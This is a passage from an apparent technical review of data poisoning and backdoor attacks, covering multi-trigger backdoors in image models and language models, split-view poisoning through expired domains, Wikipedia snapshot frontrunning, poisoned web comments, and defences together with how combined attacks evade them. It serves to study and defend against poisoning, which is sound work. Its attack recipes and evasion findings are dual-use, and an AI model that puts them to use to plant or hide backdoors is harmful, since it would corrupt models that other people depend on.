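A single attacker can design triggers so that each makes the others more effective. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) aims to plant a trigger for every one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Doing this with an ordinary attack that needs hundreds of images per class would require poisoning more than 10% of the dataset.

The researchers first ran sample images through a pre-trained network and compressed its features to 30 numbers per image. For each class, they turned each of the 30 numbers into a 1 if the class average was above the centre of all the class averages, and a 0 otherwise. The trigger for that class was this 30-digit code, printed as a grid of black and white squares in the top left of the picture. Similar classes get similar codes, so an image poisoned for one class also helps the model learn squares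 that other classes use.

With two poisoned images per class, or 0.16% of the dataset, the coded grids reached an average ASR of 80.1% over all 1,000 classes, while randomly coloured grids with no designed features in common reached 0.1%. With eight images per class, the random grids reached 100%. The coded grids reached 95.7%, because 30 squares were too few to give every class a distinct code. A thousand unrelated triggers can therefore coexist in one model, but each needs more poisoned images. The model learned the coded grids gradually, along with the ordinary classes. It learned the random grids only after about 70 epochs, when it had begun to overfit, so a defender who stopped training earlier would have avoided them.

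Alex and colleagues cite this work as an earlier case of attacks that help each other. It may not explain what happened to the single-pixel attack on GTSRB, because the triggers there were not designed to share features.

An attacker can also plant several triggers for the same target. Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, used up to ten triggers for each of five target classes, and any one of them was enough to activate the attack. Each trigger is a greyscale picture from the target class, which a neural network hides invisibly inside another image. With all 50 triggers in CIFAR-10, the ASR was 99.88%, and clean accuracy was 93.94%, compared with 94.69% for a clean model. A defender who disabled one trigger would still face nine others for that class. The triggers may coexist easily partly because they come from the target class and contain features that the model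 already associates with it.

Attackers also stack several triggers on one image so that each can be fainter. *A4O* (Vu, Tran and colleagues, 2025) combined slight warping, very faint noise and mild sharpening, and reached an ASR of 99.96% on CIFAR-10. Warping and sharpening each exceeded 90% in models trained on them alone, so the stack's main benefit to the attacker was concealment. Vu and colleagues also trained the model on correctly labelled images with only one part of the stack, which taught it to respond mainly to the full combination. Single parts then worked only about 20% to 40% of the time, so a defender who tested them one by one would underestimate the attack.

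### Several triggers in a language model

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, tested whether several backdoors can coexist in one model, using three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on ten tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, with about 500 examples per task. Their triggers were the phrases "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France". Each trigger appeared in 150 examples with a wrong label, or 3% of the data, so 9% of the data was poisoned in total.

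Every trigger stayed within two points of its solo ASR in all three models. "James Bond" fell from 89.45% to 88.21% in LLaMA 3.2-3B. The largest change was a rise of 1.45 points, for "Martin King" in Qwen 2.5-3B. "Tom Jerry", an unplanted phrase, produced the attacker's answer about 20% of the time with or without the extra triggers, so about 20 points of each ASR are ordinary errors. All three triggers produced the same kind of wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when attackers want conflicting outputs.

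The researchers then chose triggers that resemble each other. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and tokens that it treats alike have similar embeddings. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained LLaMA with "James Bond" and two other phrases. They chose these phrases, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", from the close, intermediate or distant neighbours of "James Bond" in embedding space. They then tested fragments of the original trigger, and versions with other words between its two halves.

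| Test phrase | "James Bond" only | With close triggers | With middling triggers | With distant triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 87% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| James | 43% | 71% | 52% | 43% |
| Bond | 41% | 52% | 46% | 45% |
| James, 20 other tokens, Bond | 44% | 86% | 65% | 46% |

Adding close triggers hardly changed the ASR of the full phrase, but it made the phrase's fragments much more effective as triggers. Distant triggers also added poison but had little effect, so the amount of poison alone can't explain the gain. Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the model learns one shared region for similar triggers instead of memorising each phrase. Gemma and Qwen showed the same pattern.

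This helps an attacker who wants to spread a trigger across a long text, where a search for the exact phrase would miss it. But it also makes the backdoor easier for users to notice. If "James" alone produces the attacker's answer 71% of the time, the model will give wrong answers on many ordinary texts that mention someone called James.

There is also evidence of sharing between backdoors with different effects. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied eight backdoors in each of six language models from three families. The behaviours came in pairs: switching to French or German, writing something positive or negative, writing only in capitals or only in lower case, and continuing with "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". For most backdoors, the researchers poisoned 1% of the samples in each training batch. They then trained the model to ignore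 one trigger by showing it that trigger followed by ordinary text, and measured the ASR of the other seven backdoors.

In Llama-3.1-8B, teaching the model to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French one, and so did removing either of the capitalisation backdoors. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. Unlike Li and colleagues, Bouger and colleagues ran a control, training on clean text with no triggers. This did not weaken the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain these results.

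To see why removing one backdoor sometimes disabled another, they measured how far each removal shifted the activations (the intermediate values a network computes) in every part of the model. A removal tended to disable another backdoor when it shifted activations in nearly the same pattern as removing that backdoor directly. In the four Llama and Qwen models, the average rank correlation between the difference in the two patterns and the other backdoor's remaining ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match in ordering. Many of the data points are successive steps of the same training runs, which makes the relationship look better supported than it is.

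All eight triggers were three unusual words in a row, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore that format. If so, the backdoors share less than the results suggest. A backdoor with a different kind of trigger, such as the file paths mentioned earlier, might survive the same treatment.

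## Closing channels before data is accepted

Before any training, a defender can control which files and labels enter the dataset, when they enter and who supplies them.

### Links that change after publication

Many large image datasets, such as LAION-400M, contain only links and captions. Publishers don't distribute the images because of storage cost, privacy or copyright, so each user has to download them, sometimes years later. An attacker can change the content at a link before then. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) named this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later user see different content at the same address. They studied attackers who buy expired domains that a dataset links to.

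At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, a similar dataset, for $60 a year. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some domains expired in the meantime, so an attacker with $1,000 could have controlled 0.1% of it on the day it came out. To learn whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

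Someone who buys a domain can't rewrite the captions, but can choose domains by their captions. Working on a local copy of LAION-400M, the researchers took 1,000 entries whose captions contained a word such as "apple" and replaced every image with one unrelated picture, so that the trained model would classify that picture as an apple. The attack worked for six of the ten words they tried, using 0.00025% of the dataset each time. A similar attack made a safety filter classify nine out of ten harmless pictures as unsafe.

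Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks of this kind and found none. In CC3M, a dataset for which they had the original images, they found only one sizeable domain where both the pictures and the owner had changed. The new owner was a domain speculator who served adverts.

### Content hashes

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same value. The publisher lists the hash H(x) of each image x. The user computes H(x′) for the file x′ that arrives, and discards the file if the two values differ.

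Checking downloaded images against the publisher's hashes blocks input changes and replacement after the publisher computes the hashes. An attacker who owns the domain can still delete an image from the dataset by serving any other file, which the user will discard. Images that were poisoned from the start pass the check, as do images swapped before hashing, so the publisher should compute the hashes when first collecting the images. The hashes must cover the image files. LAION-5B, a larger successor to LAION-400M, came with hashes of the addresses and captions, which don't protect the images.

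Requiring exact hash matches can discard much of a dataset. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often re-encode, crop and resize images, so the check would have discarded 62% of the available images, even though the researchers had found no attack in the dataset. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its hash matches the original's.

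After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets began including image hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But three datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes. Publishing hashes also doesn't help if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them.

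Official guidance now treats hashes as basic practice. In March 2025, NIST recommended that providers publish them and downloaders verify them, and warned that finding poison inside a large corpus "may be very difficult". *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, adds that publishers should periodically download the data again and remove or flag whatever has changed. This could save some harmlessly re-encoded files, but it requires continuing work from the publisher. The guidance still calls split-view poisoning a viable threat, though its cost figures come from the 2023 research.

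### Delayed and randomised snapshots

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers on its live site, so model builders train on the complete copies it publishes. When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, copying the English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month, took nearly a day, and went through the articles in a fixed order. Editors revert about half of malicious edits within five minutes, but if the software copies an article before a malicious edit is reverted, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently. The researchers call this frontrunning.

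The attacker can predict when the software will reach an article:

predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time the last snapshot reached the article − start of the last snapshot)

If the last snapshot reached an article seven hours after the snapshot started, the attacker edits the article shortly before the seven-hour mark of the next one. Most predictions of when a snapshot would reach an article were right to within about 30 minutes. From these errors and the speed of past reversions, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles, and up to 25.3% in some other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expect account bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below these figures.

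One defence is to copy the articles in random order. If copying takes 24 hours and a malicious edit lasts 2.5 hours, the measured average, the chance that the edit is copied is 2.5/24, or about 10%. An attacker with many accounts can keep restoring the edit. If it stays up for ten hours in total, the chance rises to 42%.

The other defence is to hold the snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Editors catch 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. The corrections have to come from trusted editors because attackers could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good content. The data is a day older as a result, which matters little for most training runs.

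Both defences work against changes that someone would soon notice. They don't stop edits that look correct to a human reader, and they work less well on articles that few people watch. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. In May 2025, the NSA still described the snapshots as happening at known times and recommended both defences.

### Caps on what one source can contribute

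A defender can also limit each source to c samples. If source i offers mᵢ samples, the dataset takes the smaller of mᵢ and c, so k colluding sources can supply at most

k × c

poisoned samples, whichever channel they use. Suppose a collector finds 100,000 images, half of them on 100 large websites with 500 images each and half on 5,000 small websites with ten each. Three of the large websites collude.

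| Cap per website | Images kept | Poison from three websites | Share of dataset | Websites needed for 1,500 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 1,500 | 1.5% | 3 |
| 50 | 55,000 | 150 | 0.27% | 30 |
| 10 | 51,000 | 30 | 0.06% | 150 |

A cap of 50 images per website removes 90% of the poison and 45% of the data. Lowering the cap to ten removes only another 4,000 images, because most of the remaining data comes from small websites.

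The cap should be a number of samples rather than a percentage. In a dataset of 100 million documents, a cap of 0.001% would let one source supply 1,000 of them, four times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor.

The bound holds only if the defender knows k, and an attacker can raise k by creating new sources. Someone who controls three websites and sets up 27 more can again contribute 1,500 images under a cap of 50. If a new source costs p dollars, B poisoned samples cost about pB/c. The protection from the cap therefore depends on p, which is close to zero for free upload accounts. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks on recommendation systems that work this way, with fake users who submit ratings to promote a product.

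Caps do more against expired domains, which cost money. The cheapest attack on a list of links starts with domains that host many images for their price. With a cap of 50, controlling 40,000 images in LAION-400M would take at least 800 domains. The defender might also accept only sources that existed before some date, but an expired domain passes that test, so the date to check is when the current owner bought it. (Reliable dates can also support mathematical guarantees, which the section on certificates covers.)

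An attacker may not need to own any sources. Graf and colleagues estimated in 2026 how often a comment posted on someone else's website would reach a language model's training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. When they replaced real comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of these pages, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of an openly documented training pipeline. Together, these figures imply that a poisoned comment would reach the training data from about 0.13% of all the pages.

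To place 250 documents, the attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300 if they first picked out pages with comment sections. Many sites block automated posting, so the real numbers may be higher. A per-site cap wouldn't stop an attacker who posts one comment per website, since each comment counts towards an honest site's quota. Nor do hashes help if the comment was already there when the crawler first visited, or a delay if nobody moderates the page.

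Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments during text extraction, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive crawls to flag pages with new comments. Stripping is the most complete defense against poisoned comments, but it also discards all the honest discussion in them.

### Labelling the same item more than once

If several people label each item independently and the majority decides, one dishonest annotator can't change a label alone. Suppose a project has 100 annotators and randomly assigns three of them to each of 50,000 images. Two dishonest annotators who agree on a wrong label can impose it only on the images they both see, about 30 in total. With one label per image, they would have controlled 1,000. Ten dishonest annotators would control about 1,290 images instead of 5,000. This takes three times as much labelling, and the assignment has to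 be random, or the colluders will choose the same images.

This blocks most label changes and many dirty-label insertions, because honest annotators will label a frog with a patch as a frog. It does not stop clean-label attacks, because annotators will also label a striped truck as a truck, which is correct. The annotators also have to see the files that the model will train on. In the "apple" attack, the captions matched the original pictures, so people who checked them when the list was published would have approved them.

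For web data, Carlini and colleagues and the NSA suggest similar checks that accept an image-caption pair only if it appears on many websites. An attacker then needs many websites, but the dataset loses anything that appears only once, including a lot of good material.

### Removing duplicates

Removing duplicates limits attacks that insert the same sample many times. It would have reduced the 1,000 copies of one picture in the "apple" attack to a single image. It does little against an ordinary backdoor, because 500 different pictures with the same small patch are not duplicates. In the experiment with comments, removing duplicate documents did not change how much poison survived. The NSA recommends removing duplicates because accidental ones make models overfit.

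Careless removal of duplicates can open a new channel for attack. Some filters delete every copy of a duplicated image, so an attacker can remove a legitimate image by uploading a copy of it. Others keep one copy at random and ignore the labels, so if an attacker uploads a copy with a wrong label, it replaces the original half the time. A defender can avoid both problems by keeping the copy from the most trusted source. A defender who also relies on agreement between websites has to count the copies before removing them.

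*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) found that removing duplicates can also reveal what is in the training data. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular photo. They insert a copy with a wrong label. If the photo is in the dataset, a filter that deletes all duplicates removes both, and the model never learns the wrong label. If the photo isn't there, the copy stays and the model memorises it. The attacker then has the finished model classify the photo and checks its confidence in the wrong label.

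On CIFAR-10, one inserted copy per photo was enough to identify 98% of the photos that were in the dataset, while wrongly flagging 0.01% of those that weren't. Without duplicate removal, the best attack tested identified 6.3% at the same false alarm rate. Keeping one copy of exact duplicates lowered the figure from 98% to 40.9%. But if the filter also removes near-duplicates, the attacker can make eight variants that each count as duplicates of the photo but not of each other. With these, the attacker identified 90.4%. The attack needs so few samples that a cap on each source wouldn't prevent it.

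Poison filters can leak in the same way if they judge samples or participants by comparing them with each other. Debenedetti and colleagues tested FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning that gives less weight to participants who send similar updates. The attacker joined the training with photos of the same person who appeared in the target's photos, then checked whether the model learned from them. If it didn't, the target was probably taking part. The attacker guessed correctly 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a strong attacker who didn't exploit the filter, though the test had only five honest participants.

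*Curation Leaks* (2026) describes attacks on private examples that guide data selection but never enter the training set. A trusted set may carry a similar risk if a defender uses it to choose which data to keep, as the filter based on loss histories does. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because models memorise repeated data much more readily, which makes leaving it in worse for privacy.

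### Signed records of origin

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The NSA recommends that the supplier sign the original data and that whoever changes it later sign the new version. An append-only log records each change, including crops and resizes. Before each training run, the defender verifies the database and stops if the check fails.

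These records reveal when someone without a key changes labels or inputs after the data has been accepted. They also reveal deletions, which none of the other controls can detect. Keeping them requires the defender to store old versions, manage keys and log every edit.

A signature shows who supplied a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the file may already have been poisoned when the supplier signed it. Similarly, NSA says that content credentials, which are signed notes attached to a picture or video about its origin and edits, don't establish that the content is true. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) notes that standard procedures also miss insiders and outsiders who use a trusted developer's name or credentials to modify an existing dataset.

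Most web pages carry no signature. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, calls poisoning at web scale "increasingly practical" and urges organisations to vet their sources and keep checking where data came from. NSA advises organisations that can't do such checks not to use web-crawled datasets for now. If they use them anyway, even an unsigned log of addresses and download dates is useful, because once someone finds one poisoned sample, the log shows what else came from the same place.

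## Why defences built for one attack fail against several

Most methods for detecting poisoned data look for a sign that sets it apart, such as one odd class or one tight group of samples, and a second attack can hide that sign. Alex and colleagues tested eight published defences against each attack in their study separately, then against the attacks combined. None of the eight stopped every attack in the combined test while keeping accuracy on clean data close to normal.

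### One class that stands out

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, look for the backdoor in a trained model. If a small patch turns any picture into a truck, then a small change is enough to move every picture into the truck class. Moving every picture into an unattacked class should take a much larger change. For each class t, the defender searches for the smallest change that works. A changed picture is

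x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

where Δ is a pattern and the mask m sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel. The search minimises

loss(f(x′), t) + λ|m|

over a set of clean pictures. Here |m| is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets the penalty for a large mask. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures ended up in class t.

The defender then has one mask size per class and looks for an unusually small one. They take the median size, and then the median distance of the sizes from it, known as the median absolute deviation (MAD). Each class gets an anomaly index:

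index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class counts as attacked if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

The table works through the test for ten classes with invented mask sizes.

| | One class attacked | Six classes attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Mask sizes of attacked classes | 15 | 12, 15, 18, 21, 24, 27 |
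| Mask sizes of clean classes | 70, 74, 77, 80, 82, 85, 88, 91, 95 | 77, 82, 88, 95 |
| Median | 81 | 25.5 |
| MAD | 7 | 12 |
| Index of attacked classes | 6.4 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| Index of clean classes | 0.1 to 1.3 | 2.9 to 3.9 |

The test works when only one class is attacked. When six of the ten classes are attacked, the median mask size falls among the attacked classes, so their small masks look normal. The four clean classes become the outliers, but the test doesn't flag them because their masks are larger than the median.

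With these sizes, the test would still detect the attacked classes if there were four, but not if there were five. The test failed sooner on real models. Wang and colleagues could detect at most 3 attacked classes out of 10 on handwritten digits and 8 out of 43 on GTSRB. They had assumed that most classes would be clean, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden wouldn't plant many backdoors in one model. That assumption is reasonable for one attacker, but independent attackers can't coordinate to keep the number low.

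The search for masks still worked when the median test failed. Even with all 43 GTSRB classes attacked, Wang and colleagues recovered a trigger for each class and trained the model to ignore it, which cut the average ASR to 2.83%. A defender who expects several attacks could therefore skip the median test and treat every class as attacked. If several triggers target the same class, the defender needs to run repeated rounds of this defence. With nine white squares in different positions, one round found only one trigger, but three rounds brought the ASR of all nine below 5%.

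Alex and colleagues adapted the method to filter training data by removing images that strongly activate the neurons linked to a recovered trigger. With this defence, the average ASR on GTSRB was 9.72% for single attacks and 89.24% for combined attacks. The combined-attack figure is the same as with no defence, so the test apparently flagged nothing.

They attribute this to the shift in the median. That explanation fits CIFAR-10 well, because seven attacks with randomly drawn targets would hit about five of its ten classes on average. It fits GTSRB less well, because six attacks can hit at most six of its 43 classes. That hardly moves the median, and it is fewer than the eight that Wang and colleagues could still detect. The attacks in the two studies differ, and some other effect of combining attacks may have made the masks less distinctive.

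### One cluster or one direction

The model classifies a patched frog image labelled "truck" and a real truck image the same way, but for different reasons. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) looks for this difference in the network's activations. The defender trains a model on the untrusted data, records the last hidden layer's activations for each training image, and compresses them to ten numbers. The k-means algorithm then divides each class's images into two clusters, assigning each image to the cluster with the nearer centre.

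The algorithm produces two clusters even when the class is clean, so the defender has to judge whether the division is real. One measure is the silhouette score. If a is an image's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the other cluster, its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all images is near 0 when the clusters overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if the average exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, and then removing the smaller cluster.

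Suppose two attackers target trucks. The class contains three groups, but the algorithm still makes two clusters. If 5,000 real trucks sit at 0 on a line, 500 patched images at 12 and 500 noisy images at −10, k-means puts the patched images in one cluster and everything else in the other. Removing the smaller cluster leaves the noisy images in the training data. The mixed cluster is also more spread out, which lowers the silhouette score, so the defender may conclude that the class is clean and remove nothing.

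Chen and colleagues tested poison from several sources and separated it from clean data almost perfectly. In one test, they combined the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and added poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s. But the poisoned digits all carried the same kind of trigger, a pattern in the corner, so the test gives little evidence about attacks that look different from each other.

They also found that the silhouette score can miss poison. When they added poisoned stop signs and speed-limit signs to a class of warning signs, clustering separated the poisoned images from the clean ones perfectly, yet the score was 0.09 both with and without the poison. A slower test, in which the defender trains a new model without the suspicious cluster and checks how it classifies the removed images, did catch the attack. The new model assigned 99% of those images to their true classes rather than to the attacker's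 label. Chen and colleagues recommend this slower test, but Alex and colleagues used the silhouette score, which may explain some of the failures Alex and colleagues found.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also work on one class at a time, but they rank images along a line instead of dividing them into clusters. The defender finds the direction v in which the class's internal features vary most, and gives each image the score

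((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

where R(x) is the image's features and R̄ their average over the class. The defender then removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the model. If ε is the largest share of the class that the defender thinks could be poisoned, they remove 1.5 times that share.

This works because the poison stretches the class in one direction. If the poisoned images make up a fraction ε of the class and their centre lies a distance d from the clean centre, they add

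ε(1 − ε)d²

to the variance along the line between the two centres. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups, with only a small fraction of each on the wrong side, if d² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. Rarer poison therefore has to lie further away before the proof applies.

The proof covers one clean group and one poisoned group. Suppose that every group has variance 1 in all directions, and that one trigger moves 5% of the images 12 units in one direction while another moves a different 5% by 8 units at a right angle to it. The first trigger adds about 6.8 to the variance in its direction and the second adds about 3.0 in its own, so v points almost exactly in the first direction. The average score is then about 131 for images with the first trigger, 2.2 for images with the second and 1.3 for clean images. The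 filter would remove the first attack and leave most of the second. Running it again might find the second attack, but each round would require another full training run and discard more clean data.

A defence can also remove too few images. Alex and colleagues removed 15% of the data. If two of their CIFAR-10 attacks, with 500 images each, target the same class, poison makes up about 17% of that class. Removing 15% of the class would leave some poison behind even if the ranking were perfect.

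Tran and colleagues tested one trigger and one target at a time, and their filter often removed every poisoned image. Researchers still build on the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models that process program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses a version that, like the original, scores samples along a single dominant direction.

### The lowest losses and the smallest masks

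Other defences compare all training images at once, which avoids the problem of two attacks on one class but creates competition for a limited number of places. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that the average loss on poisoned images fell faster than on clean ones every time. (Yige Li, the first author, also led the study of ten triggers described earlier.)

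Their method has two stages. In the first, whenever the loss on an image drops below 0.5, training pushes it back up. Poisoned images are so easy to learn that many of them stay below this level anyway. The defender then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In the second stage, training minimises

(average loss on the other images) − (average loss on the images set aside)

The minus sign means the model gets worse at predicting the attacker's label from the trigger. A small sample of the poison can therefore disable the whole backdoor. Li, Koren and colleagues report that 1% was enough even when half the dataset was poisoned.

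On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images. An attack that the model learns quickly could fill all 500 places, and the second stage would then do nothing against an attack with a different trigger. Images from some attacks might never reach the lowest losses. In the combined CIFAR-10 dataset that Alex and colleagues used, the loss on images with the single-pixel trigger stayed higher than the loss on clean images.

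Alex and colleagues found the second stage of Anti-Backdoor Learning unstable, so they instead removed the 15% of images with the lowest loss and retrained from scratch. Li, Koren and colleagues had warned that simply filtering out low-loss images doesn't work well. Some poisoned images still have a high loss, and a few attacks need only 50 or 100 images to succeed. Later in training, many clean images also have a low loss. The Anti-Backdoor Learning results in this comparison therefore show how well ranking images by loss works, and the original method might have done better or worse.

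For each training image, Cognitive Distillation (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) searches for the smallest mask that keeps enough of the picture for the model to produce the same output. The mask for a clean image of a frog may have to keep most of the frog's outline, while the mask for an image with a patch may keep little more than the patch. The method treats images with unusually small masks as poisoned.

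Alex and colleagues suggest that several backdoors make these masks larger because the model has to recognise one trigger and also rule out the others, which may require using more of the image. They did not measure this directly, so it remains a guess. They changed this method too, removing the 15% of images with the smallest masks instead of using them for unlearning.

### The same defences alone and together

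The table gives the average ASR, in per cent, after each defence, for the attacks alone and together.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 alone | CIFAR-10 together | GTSRB alone | GTSRB together | Imagenette alone | Imagenette together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.20 | 81.12 | 74.41 | 89.24 | 74.04 | 72.81 |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.58 | 81.12 | 9.72 | 89.24 | 65.87 | 50.57 |
| Activation Clustering | 66.25 | 83.23 | 59.50 | 88.84 | 46.92 | 52.10 |
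| Spectral Signatures | 21.69 | 46.36 | 50.87 | 80.79 | 44.01 | 30.62 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning (modified) | 81.34 | 63.87 | 45.45 | 86.20 | 70.97 | 32.77 |
| Cognitive Distillation (modified) | 50.54 | 67.15 | 69.74 | 81.73 | 57.90 | 24.68 |

On GTSRB, all five defences did worse against the combined attacks. Part of this comes from the single-pixel attack, whose success rate also jumped with no defence. Without that attack, the average attack success rate against Spectral Signatures rises from 61% to 79%, instead of from 51% to 81%. The average against Neural Cleanse still rises from 11% to 88%, so the single-pixel attack explains little of its failure.

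The Spectral Signatures results on CIFAR-10 most clearly support the idea that one attack can hide another. Average ASR rose from 21.69% to 46.36%, and two attacks account for over 90% of the increase, with the dimple pattern rising from 1.87% to 99.80% and Narcissus from 33.89% to 94.66%. The filter still kept the noise, single-pixel and frequency attacks below 4%. A filter that uses only the strongest direction in each class would produce this kind of split, although Alex and colleagues don't report which attacks shared a target.

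If seven attacks each pick one of CIFAR-10's ten classes at random, there is a 94% chance that at least two pick the same class. On GTSRB, with six attacks and 43 classes, the chance is only about 30%, yet Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures also got worse there. Competition within a class may therefore not be the whole explanation. The attacks might also change the features that the network learns for every class, but the experiments don't test this.

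Combined attacks were not always harder to stop. On Imagenette, four of the five defences did better against them. Anti-Backdoor Learning also improved on CIFAR-10, from 81.34% to 63.87%, mainly because it stopped Narcissus and the frequency attack. Chance may again explain some of these changes, especially on Imagenette, which is small.

Several defences already failed against single attacks. On CIFAR-10, Anti-Backdoor Learning left the average ASR slightly higher than no defence did, and Activation Clustering lowered it by only 13 points. Even Spectral Signatures missed the checkerboard patch, which still worked on 88.62% of test images after filtering. Some of these failures may come from the settings, since Alex and colleagues tuned the defences on CIFAR-10 and used the same settings for the other datasets. But Abbasi and colleagues also conclude in their survey that many classic filters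 and trigger-recovery tools work against a reusable patch but struggle when the trigger differs from image to image.

The other three defences show why ASR should be read alongside clean accuracy. Frequency Analysis trains a classifier to spot unnatural ripples in images. On CIFAR-10, it mostly ruined the model even against single attacks, leaving clean accuracy at only 33%, so its average ASR of 9.90% did not mean that it worked. Against several attacks at once, its average ASR rose to 75.33%. Causal Backdoor Defense first trains a weak model to absorb the backdoors and then trains a second model to differ from it. It kept the ASR at 15.06% against all seven attacks, but clean accuracy fell to about 71%. Poisoned Sample Sensitivity, which checks how an image's features react to transformations such as rotation, barely worked on CIFAR-10 against either single or simultaneous attacks.

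BaDLoss, the defence that Alex and colleagues propose, reached 7.98% on the combined CIFAR-10 attacks. However, it removed 40% of the training data, while three of the filters in the table removed 15%, so these averages don't show how BaDLoss would compare if they all removed the same amount.

### Detecting and repairing a trained model

A defender who has only a trained model can't filter its training data. Li and colleagues tested four detectors, including Neural Cleanse, on CIFAR-10 models with ten triggers. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a backdoored model higher than a clean one (guessing gives 50%). The detectors did well on All2One, in which all ten triggers have the same target. AUROC was nearly 50% lower on All2All and about 40% lower on All2Random, and no detector could identify the target classes in either scheme.

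The All2One models also had ten triggers, so the number of triggers can't explain why the detectors failed. The number of target classes is a better explanation. Ten triggers with random targets would cover six or seven of the ten classes on average, much like the worked example above. All2All poses a further problem for Neural Cleanse, because a trigger that turns frogs into horses and horses into ships doesn't send every picture to one class. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors limited to certain source classes require a separate search for each pair of classes. A single All2All trigger might therefore evade the standard version of Neural Cleanse.

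One earlier method avoids comparing classes with each other. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) describes a test in which the defender finds a small change that makes the model misclassify one image, then measures how often the same change works on other images. If there is a backdoor, the change tends to resemble the trigger and works on many of them. The defender compares this rate with a fixed threshold, so the threshold stays the same when more classes are attacked. Alex and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because it detects backdoors without removing them.

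Li and colleagues also used 500 clean images to try to repair models with ten triggers. They tested plain fine-tuning on those images and four other methods. Fine-pruning first removes neurons that are inactive on clean images. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) trains the model to match the internal behaviour of a fine-tuned copy. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes the neurons that do the most damage when disturbed, and the Anti-Backdoor Model (ABM) uses interactions between triggers. The table gives the average ASR that remained.

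| Repair method | All2One | All2All | All2Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 82% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning | 80% | 70% | 86% |
| Fine-pruning | 65% | 64% | 80% |
| NAD | 31% | 54% | 63% |
| ANP | 10% | 68% | 79% |
| ABM | 24% | 49% | 68% |

ANP was the best method when all triggers had one target (All2One), but among the worst on All2Random. NAD and ANP also reduced clean accuracy by six to nine points. The paper's text gives 58.7% for ABM on All2All, but the detailed results give 49.30%. The text also says that no method fully removed any trigger, although ANP brought the one-pixel trigger to 0.00% under All2One.

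Li and colleagues tested repair only on the ten triggers together, so their figures don't show how much better the same methods would do against one trigger in the same set-up. They report that combinations of methods did much better in preliminary tests, where adding an unlearning step before fine-tuning or ANP brought the ASR to 3% or less, with clean accuracy above 90%. They give few details of those tests and don't say which labelling scheme they used.

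### Why every filter needs an assumption

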